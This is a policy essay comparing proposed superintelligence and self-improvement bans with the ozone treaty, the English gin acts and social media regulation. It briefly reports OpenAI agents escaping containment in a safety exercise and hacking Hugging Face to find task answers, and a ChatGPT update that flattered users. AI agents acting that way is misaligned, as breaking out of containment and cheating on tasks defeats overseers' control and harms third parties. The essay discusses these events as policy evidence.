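In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn does the same. He thought some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced plans for the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), relying on a summary of the act, writes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own main goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

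| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would have to obey | How officials would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; very large training runs during the pause | Any person or organisation | Company plans, charters and monitoring by a new department |
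| Khanna | AI that improves itself or changes its own controls, until an agency approves | AI developers, with most attention on four large American companies | Independent auditors inside each leading company, licences and rules on chips |

Khanna's approach has a practical advantage, because auditors inside a company could see how its staff use AI, which nobody could judge reliably from the finished model. A researcher might use a model to correct code, to run a hundred experiments overnight, or to choose the experiments and train its successor while people watch. The first is ordinary programming and the last is clearly recursive self-improvement, but a law would need a boundary between them. An auditor could check, for instance, who approved each training run or whether a model could start one without a person's permission.

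The boundary already matters. In November the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A strict ban would therefore slow companies immediately, which is what its supporters want and its critics' main objection.

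### Would the larger bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw systems that people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

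The objection is strong, at least on the sponsors' reading of their bill. A company could argue that its model only assists researchers and so does not "automate" research, but it would risk prison terms by relying on that one word. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. Many systems would fall outside it, but it would probably cover the leading general models. The ban on precursor traits also has no end date, unlike the pause on large training runs.

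The sponsors could reduce the problem by setting a test for each trait, such as a score on a hacking exercise above which a model becomes illegal. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* supports this kind of change. It argues that a law cannot work if it defines the banned system by its result, such as human extinction, because regulators must act before the result happens. It also argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete steps towards a weapon. The Sanders and Casar bill follows this advice by listing precursors, but its phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is much vaguer than a limit on enriched uranium.

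### Does the ozone comparison hold?

AI compares quite well with ozone-destroying chemicals on the number of producers. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from only about a dozen developers. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A government that controlled the supply of chips could restrict even developers it didn't know about.

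**Visibility.** Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for "closing the gates" to superintelligence with firm limits on computing power, because computing power is much easier to control than software. How easy it is depends on the limit. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100 from 2022:

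- A run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts of power, as much as several hundred thousand homes use. Satellites and electricity companies would notice.
- A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the bill, needs about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary data centre.

The threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling each year to about a third of what it had been. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 in three years. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its widely used model of late 2024 with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, already below the threshold.

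Inspectors cannot tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions, and a forbidden training run releases nothing into the air that a distant laboratory could measure. They would need access to the site, its records or the chips themselves. Companies may not always know what their own chips are doing either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their task. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

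Refrigerators kept food just as cold with a replacement gas. Supporters of a superintelligence ban suggest that companies could instead build specialised systems, for example to design medicines, or keep selling models as capable as today's. These would meet many needs, but not those of a customer who wants the most capable general system. DuPont could earn money from the replacement gas, while an AI company that has raised money on the promise of much stronger models would lose part of what its investors paid for.

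**Rivalry between states.** In 1987 American officials estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had little reason to fear that other countries would cheat. By contrast, Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected international control of AI, according to Roll Call.

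If superintelligence would probably escape everyone's control, winning the race would be worthless, and each country would be better off stopping even if its rivals continued. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a treaty first requires the United States and China to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then to agree on a way to check each other. Governments that doubt the danger lack this reason to stop. Some company leaders take a position in between. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

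Trade limits would also work differently for AI, because customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, while a foreign model can reach users over the internet. Controls on chip exports are more like the ozone treaty's rules, because chips are physical goods that few companies make.

CFCs kept leaking from old refrigerators after production ended, but the remaining quantity could only shrink. People can copy an open-weight model without limit and train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, so a production ban could only stop companies from publishing stronger ones. The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban possession, so it could make criminals of people who had lawfully downloaded a model that turned out to have a precursor trait.

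The ozone treaty cost consumers little, and people kept their refrigerators. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up any advances the technology might have brought in medicine and science, which nobody can estimate well. Casar himself spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

Some supporters of a ban would go beyond limits on computing power. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also proposes to ban research into more efficient AI methods. It argues that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary computers, any ban would have to become much harsher and would fail sooner. Better methods probably would undermine a limit on computing power. But the ozone treaty never had to restrict what chemists could study or publish. A ban on research would restrict freedom much more, and *Why a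 research ban?* admits that no law can stop scientists from thinking.

### The argument from irreversible harm

The main argument for banning superintelligence before anyone builds it is that building it might be a mistake nobody could correct. Parliament could repeal the gin acts that failed, and drug regulators can withdraw medicines that turn out to be dangerous. If an AI system that people could not control killed or permanently overpowered them, they could not try again. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people cannot manage the risk of human extinction by trial and error.

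Supporters add that a ban is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. If scientists later learn to control superintelligence, governments can lift the ban and people will have lost only time. Companies are unlikely to stop on their own, because each fears that its rivals will continue. Bernie Sanders's Senate office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to act on these promises.

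A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. If those advances would save a million lives a year, a ten-year ban would lead to 10 million deaths, which are also irreversible. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the ban would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. On these assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent would readily favour a ban that works, while someone who puts it at one in a million would reject it.

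There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate that probability. A ban might also reduce the danger by less than its supporters hope, or even increase it, if a less careful country built the system instead. The negotiators in Montreal also lacked complete evidence, since scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic hole, but they had laboratory chemistry and a measured loss of ozone. The evidence on superintelligence consists of theoretical arguments and early warnings such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. That escape shows that companies can temporarily lose control of current systems, but not that a stronger system would destroy humanity.

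### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that policies limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, which they call "non-proliferation", are likely to fail because the knowledge needed to build the models is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. A government would therefore need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep the limits in place.

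Narayanan and Kapoor also think that non-proliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, a fault or security breach at one of them affects everyone who relies on it. Defenders elsewhere also have less experience of the technology, so they are unprepared when a restricted model leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and governments can improve their defences against pandemics, which would help even if no AI ever designed a virus.

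This is a form of harm reduction, and a persuasive one for harms from many separate misuses. Banks, for example, can learn from one fraud how to stop the next. It is a weaker answer to a single system that escapes control and cannot be stopped, because resilience works only if people survive the first failure and can still respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scenario is unlikely, partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, giving institutions time to adapt. METR's estimate suggests that progress inside the laboratories is speeding up. That does not refute their view, because they distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to widespread use. But a danger that arose inside a laboratory would not depend on widespread use.

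In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Supporters of a ban can answer that governments must still choose without knowing the probability, and that allowing development to continue is also a choice.

The two approaches conflict most directly over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a way to spread defensive skills and avoid dependence on a few companies, while supporters of a ban object that nobody can recall released copies. The two approaches conflict much less over reporting rules. Requiring companies to report escapes like OpenAI's quickly, and protecting employees who report them, would help outsiders prepare for accidents and help officials enforce a ban if Congress passed one. Such rules would not require lawmakers to define superintelligence.

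## How far the gin comparison holds for platforms and AI

Writers have compared gin with newer technologies since at least 2008, often to support views they already held about government policy. The comparison helps only if gin resembles social media and AI in the features that determine whether a ban or a regulation works, such as how easily people can make the product illegally.

### Gin, television and the web

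The best-known comparison comes from Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and wrote about internet use. In *Gin, Television, and Cognitive Surplus* (2008), he argued that the English moved from the countryside to cities so suddenly that they could cope only by drinking heavily for a generation. Public libraries, museums and wider schooling came later, once people began to see a crowded city as an asset.

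Shirky thought television had done for Americans what gin had done earlier, when they suddenly had free time after the Second World War. They watched about 200 billion hours a year, roughly 2,000 times the 98 million or so hours of work that had gone into Wikipedia by 2008. He hoped the web would draw a little of that time into making and sharing things.

If the gin craze ended because society adapted, as Shirky's story suggests, then neither the near-ban of 1736 nor the licences of 1751 mattered much, and lawmakers facing a new technology should mostly wait and build better institutions. Shirky himself was not arguing for or against any law.

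The journalist Scott Rosenberg enjoyed Shirky's gin history but called it "almost certainly an oversimplification" in *Clay Shirky and the cognitive surplus* (2008). *Shirky and History* (2008), by the software designer Mark Bernstein (not the law professor Gaia Bernstein), was harsher. Bernstein pointed out that Londoners bought almost everything from pushcarts, so Shirky's gin carts prove little. He added that medieval northern Europeans had lived largely on beer for months of the year. The peak of 2.2 gallons of gin a head did not seem very high to him, since Russians drink more vodka than that.

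Replying in the comments on Jill Walker Rettberg's post *cognitive surplus take 2*, Shirky insisted that the gin craze was a "collective bender of historic proportions", even by modern British standards, but accepted that his explanation for it was debatable. Bernstein answered that urbanisation took much longer than the craze lasted. He added that if early industry had driven people to drink, the effect should have been strongest in the Midlands and the Welsh mining towns.

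Shirky was probably closer to the truth about how much people drank. At its 1743 peak, gin supplied four to five litres of pure alcohol per adult, roughly half of what a British adult now drinks in total. But people also drank a great deal of beer, and beer drinking hardly changed as gin declined, which suggests that gin had not simply replaced it.

Bernstein has the better case on causes. By the usual estimates, London grew from about 575,000 people in 1700 to 675,000 in 1750, far more slowly than in the previous century. Low duties, unlicensed sale and good wages explain the timing better than population growth does. The institutions also came too late. The British Museum dates from 1753, but Parliament did not let towns fund public libraries until 1850. Rettberg's summary of the talk mistakenly placed the craze in the nineteenth century, which hides most of this gap.

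Warner and colleagues found that the craze largely ran its course, which gives Shirky some support. However, they thought people drank less because they had seen the damage gin did. That is a much less reassuring reason to wait, since the damage has to happen first.

### Prohibition as a warning

Shirky presented the web as the cure for television. Derek Thompson, a writer at The Atlantic, later called social media "attention alcohol" in WBUR's *Reframing How We Think About Social Media Can Help Curb Endless Scrolling* (2021). The phrase suggests treating social media as most countries treat alcohol, which is legal for adults and subject to limits.

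Others use American Prohibition to argue that limits will fail. Winner (2026), in *Child's play*, sees merit in keeping under-16s off social media but expects the equivalent of stills and moonshine, with hackers and unscrupulous technology companies replacing the mob. Australia's experience fits this only loosely. Most children there did not need an illicit supplier, because the lawful platforms had left their accounts open. The American age checks on pornography are a closer match, since searches moved towards a site that ignored the law.

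The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, borrows a different idea from the same period. *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) divides people who want to restrict AI into "Baptists", who sincerely fear it, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the restrictions. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the pairing in 1983 to explain why Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from bans on Sunday liquor sales. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Andreessen accepts some scepticism about AI but thinks it has become a moral panic.

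The history of English gin only partly supports this theory. Distillers fought the near-ban of 1736, so they were not secretly backing the reformers. Established shopkeepers presumably did gain from the 1751 rules, which shut out the poorest sellers. Incumbent firms can therefore profit from moderate regulation as well as from a ban, and moderate regulation may suit them better because they can keep trading.

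Some critics of AI use history to argue that harmful technologies can be banned. In *They ban products, don't they?*, Bjarnason rejects the claim that nobody can ban progress. He argues that AI models are products and that governments ban harmful products all the time, citing asbestos and leaded petrol. Both examples show that bans can succeed, but that they come slowly. Experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and at least one country still sold it for cars until 2021.

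### Gin as a moral panic

In *Binge drinking and moral panics*, the historian Peter Borsay compares the gin craze with British worries about young people's binge drinking in the 2000s and describes both as moral panics. In a moral panic, as he uses the term, campaigners and the media turn an event into a symbol of wider anxieties, which give it much of its force. In the gin years these anxieties included London's growth, rising wages among workers, neglectful mothers, France and a complacent government. Printing had expanded after the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, so reformers could spread their case cheaply.

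Hogarth's prints were part of that campaign, and *Gin Lane* still dominates the memory of the period. Brown reports that it appears so reliably at conferences on alcohol history that people jokingly sound a "gin lane klaxon" on social media. People who compare Instagram with gin are often comparing it with Hogarth's picture.

Others have turned the idea into an argument against regulating AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (May 2023), Grady and Castro describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders, and in 1927 a physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. Grady and Castro concluded that lawmakers should hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI. ITIF made a milder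 version of the argument in August 2026. It wrote that every wave of new technology triggers a reflex to "protect the children", but accepted that chatbots need some regulation.

The cycle's weakness is its choice of examples. Books, records and films all turned out well, so fears about them faded, whereas early warnings about cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs proved right. Even among the reassuring examples, some fears came true. The American musicians' union feared that recordings would destroy jobs, and thousands of cinema musicians did lose their work when films gained sound. In 1942 the union stopped its members from making records, and it lifted the ban in return for royalties.

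Calling the alarm over gin a moral panic does not settle how much harm gin did. Borsay himself writes that there are realities behind the images.

### Alarms that came too late

In *Moral Panic or Public Health Crisis?*, Lawrence and Yan (2025) list products that have alarmed parents and lawmakers over the past century, from television to opioid painkillers. In hindsight, some of the concerns look naive, while others look justified or seem to have come only after an industry had grown too powerful to regulate easily. Gin became similarly hard to regulate. By 1733, four years after the first act, landowners who sold grain to distillers had enough influence to get it repealed.

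Leaded petrol is a clear case of a late response. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* explains that an equally effective alcohol additive was available in 1925 and that experts judged it cleaner. For decades afterwards, nearly all the research came from the industry or scientists it paid. At the peak in the mid-1970s, cars released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly once governments began to phase out leaded petrol.

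In the same volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner argue that false alarms are rare. They examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation, and found only four in which governments had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the response caused some deaths.

That does not make the other 84 cases real dangers. Some were still undecided, some had never led to regulation and others involved trading one risk for another. A commentary on the Cambridge Network website criticises the definition of a false alarm, which required both government action and high confidence that the risk was low, so a groundless scare that never became law could not count. The figure of four in 88 is therefore a poor guide to how often worries about a new technology prove wrong, although leaded petrol still shows how much harm ignoring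 a justified worry can do.

Waiting for better evidence is especially difficult when a product changes quickly. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. By the time a study of one version of an app appears, users may have a different one. In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Gaia Bernstein fears a similar delay over children's chatbots. Unlike Grady and Castro, who wanted to pause the rules, she wants to pause the chatbots.

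### Listing the differences

Borsay avoids loose analogies by listing the differences between the gin era and modern binge drinking as carefully as the similarities. He finds that gin drinkers were mostly poor and probably drank steadily, while modern binge drinkers were better off, young and often performing for an audience. Reformers in the 1730s and 1740s worried about children mainly as victims of drunken mothers, whereas the binge-drinking panic was about young people's own drinking.

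Applying this rule to social media shows a similar contrast, because campaigners now worry about children as users. They also direct most of their anger at the companies, while the gin acts mainly punished poor sellers. The table covers eight features that affect which policy is likely to work. "Advanced AI models" means the most capable general models of their time.

| | Gin | Social media | Chatbots | Advanced AI models |
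|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it illicitly | Low | Low to build, hard to fill with users | Low with an open-weight model | Very high to train, low to copy |
| Lawful suppliers | Few large distillers, thousands of sellers | About ten large platforms | A few large firms, many small apps | About a dozen developers in mid-2025 |
| Can the maker change it after sale? | No | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, unless it runs on the user's computer | Yes, until the maker publishes the parameters |
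| Can officials measure the dose? | Yes, in gallons | Time, but not its effect | Time, but not its effect | Only the computing power used in training |
| Pull from other users | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Strong between rival firms and states |
| Benefits lost under a ban | Small for most, since beer remained | Contact, news, small business | Help with work and study | Unknown, perhaps very large |
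| Harm to non-users | Children and neighbours | People whom users bully or deceive | Some, mainly families | Possibly everyone |
| State's financial interest | Large, from excise | Small in most countries | Small so far | Large hopes of growth and power |

### Who can make it

Illegal gin sellers in the 1730s seldom needed a hidden still. A secret social network is cheap to build but nearly useless until people join it. Illicit chatbots are much more realistic because one person can run a model without other users. In November 2026, for example, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running the AI model Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop.

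The cost of illicit production is therefore a reason to regulate ordinary chatbots rather than ban them. On this measure, the case for a production ban is much stronger for advanced models, because a criminal could not easily hide the chips needed to train one. A ban loses that advantage if someone steals or publishes the finished model.

The number of lawful suppliers mostly affects where officials apply a rule. The gin act of 1736 and the distilling ban of 1757 showed that a few makers are easier to police than thousands of sellers. Few enough companies make platforms and advanced AI that either a ban or regulation could start with them. Lawrence and Yan argue from drugs and gambling that regulating the users of addictive products often backfires, and does so unfairly. Australia's law is consistent with this argument, since it fines companies but not children.

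Dealing with a few large companies also has a drawback. Lawrence and Yan warn that companies can use their money to distort research. Poor street sellers in the 1730s had no such influence.

### Dose and the pull of other users

Excise officers could measure gin in gallons, so governments could tax it by quantity or ration it, as Sweden did. Platforms have more detailed records of each person's use, down to the minute, but time spent is a poor measure of harm because an hour of messaging a cousin counts the same as an hour of watching videos about self-harm. Time limits and taxes on use would treat both hours alike, so rules on design are likely to do more good for each hour of use they affect.

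*To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026) proposes letting users sue over compulsive use itself. The largest companies would have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent it. This would make companies pay for compulsive use without penalizing people who use the products a lot by choice. Courts would still have to distinguish compulsive use from deliberate heavy use, which is harder than measuring gin. For advanced AI models, officials can measure the computing power used in training, which helps to enforce a limit on production but is a poor measure of harm.

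A person who gave up gin could still meet friends over beer, but someone who quits Instagram while their friends stay may lose touch with them. In 2023 a team led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn asked more than a thousand American college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 if other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Self-control cannot solve that problem, so a strong pull from other users is a reason for a rule that covers a whole group at once, such as an age limit.

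The pull of other people's use is much weaker for chatbots, which work the same whether or not a friend has one. Parental controls and personal limits can therefore do more. This is one reason to doubt chatbot rules copied from social media. ITIF counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states by August 2026 and thought many of them borrowed too much from laws for platforms. With advanced models, the pull comes from rivals' fear of falling behind, which favours an international agreement over a ban in one country.

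### Benefits, bystanders and revenue

Most gin drinkers would have lost little if the trade had been closed, because beer was cheap and legal. The poor women who sold gin would have lost much more. Nepal's social media block cut families off from relatives abroad, and a general ban on chatbots would take away help that many adults use every day. The larger these losses, the stronger the case for regulation, or for banning one feature or restricting one age group, rather than a general ban.

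The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, argues that most people probably enjoy features such as endless scroll, that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers these features, and that general claims about addiction are not enough to justify restrictions. Gin had no such legal protection, so that is a real difference. But most gin drinkers presumably enjoyed gin too, and the TikTok study suggests that people can use a product they would rather see disappear.

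The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues in a post that banning children from chatbots would be even worse than banning them from social media, because it would leave the real concerns about chatbots largely unaddressed, and he calls for regulation instead. His objection is weaker against narrower bills, since banning only the most human-like companions would sacrifice fewer benefits than banning every chatbot.

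Harm to non-users strengthens the case for compulsion, because people cannot protect themselves by abstaining. A drunken parent could hurt a sober child, and a teenager without an account can still be the target of a group chat. Chatbots mainly affect the people who talk to them, though ITIF cites violent shootings as well as suicides as reasons some regulation is necessary. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, everyone would be exposed whether they used it or not, so on this point the case for prohibiting it is stronger than it was for gin.

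The need for revenue helped to end both the English near-ban and American Prohibition. Most governments have much less financial reason to lift restrictions on platforms. Britain's digital services tax, which large platforms pay on their British revenue, raised about £800 million in 2024–25, while alcohol duties raised more than £12 billion. A ban on children's accounts is therefore less likely than a ban on drink to collapse for lack of revenue. Advanced AI is closer to gin, because governments hope it will bring growth and military power. Those hopes make a ban hard to pass and harder to keep, and they also give governments a reason to regulate lightly.

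### Changing the product after sale

If Parliament in 1751 had ordered distillers to make gin a quarter weaker, the rule would have affected only gin they had not yet made, and sellers across the country would have kept selling their old stock. Officers would have had to test that stock one shop at a time. But a sealed cask that passed the test would have continued to meet the rule, because the distiller could not alter it from a distance.

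If a regulator orders a video platform to turn off autoplay for teenagers, the company changes a setting on its own servers, and every teenager gets the new version within a day or so. Nobody has to inspect a shop or destroy old stock, and if the rule turns out to be a mistake, the company can reverse the change just as quickly. This makes quality regulation far easier for platforms than it was for gin.

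The same applies to a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that many complained. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the faulty version had spread as fast as the correction.

A company that can change its product overnight can also break a rule without anyone noticing. It can bring back a banned feature for some users, or remove it and make another feature more absorbing. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials investigating it and show them a false version of its app.

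Random checks can catch the simpler tricks. Suppose a platform quietly restores autoplay for 5 per cent of its teenage users, chosen at random, and the regulator has 20 test accounts. The chance that all 20 miss the change is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. With 100 accounts it falls to 0.6 per cent. Extra accounts don't help if the company can recognise them, as Uber could. The regulator then needs the company's own records of who received which version and how long they used it. If time on the app did not fall after autoplay was turned off, either autoplay mattered little or something had replaced it.

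Lawsuits can also bring such records to light. In *AI Regulation*, Chauhan and Singh describe a verdict of 25 March 2026 in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing platforms that addicted and harmed a young woman. The case concerned the platforms' design, not what people had posted. *To Fix Social Media* supports such cases but argues that they are unlikely to change companies' behaviour much, because causation is very hard to prove and only extreme injuries qualify.

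Gaia Bernstein points out that most product recalls are voluntary, and that the power to order one matters because it makes companies test more carefully beforehand. That power should work well for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, since customers wouldn't have to return anything.

Open-weight models are the exception, because published copies, like gin already sold, can't be recalled. Rules for them have to apply before release, and testers have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards.
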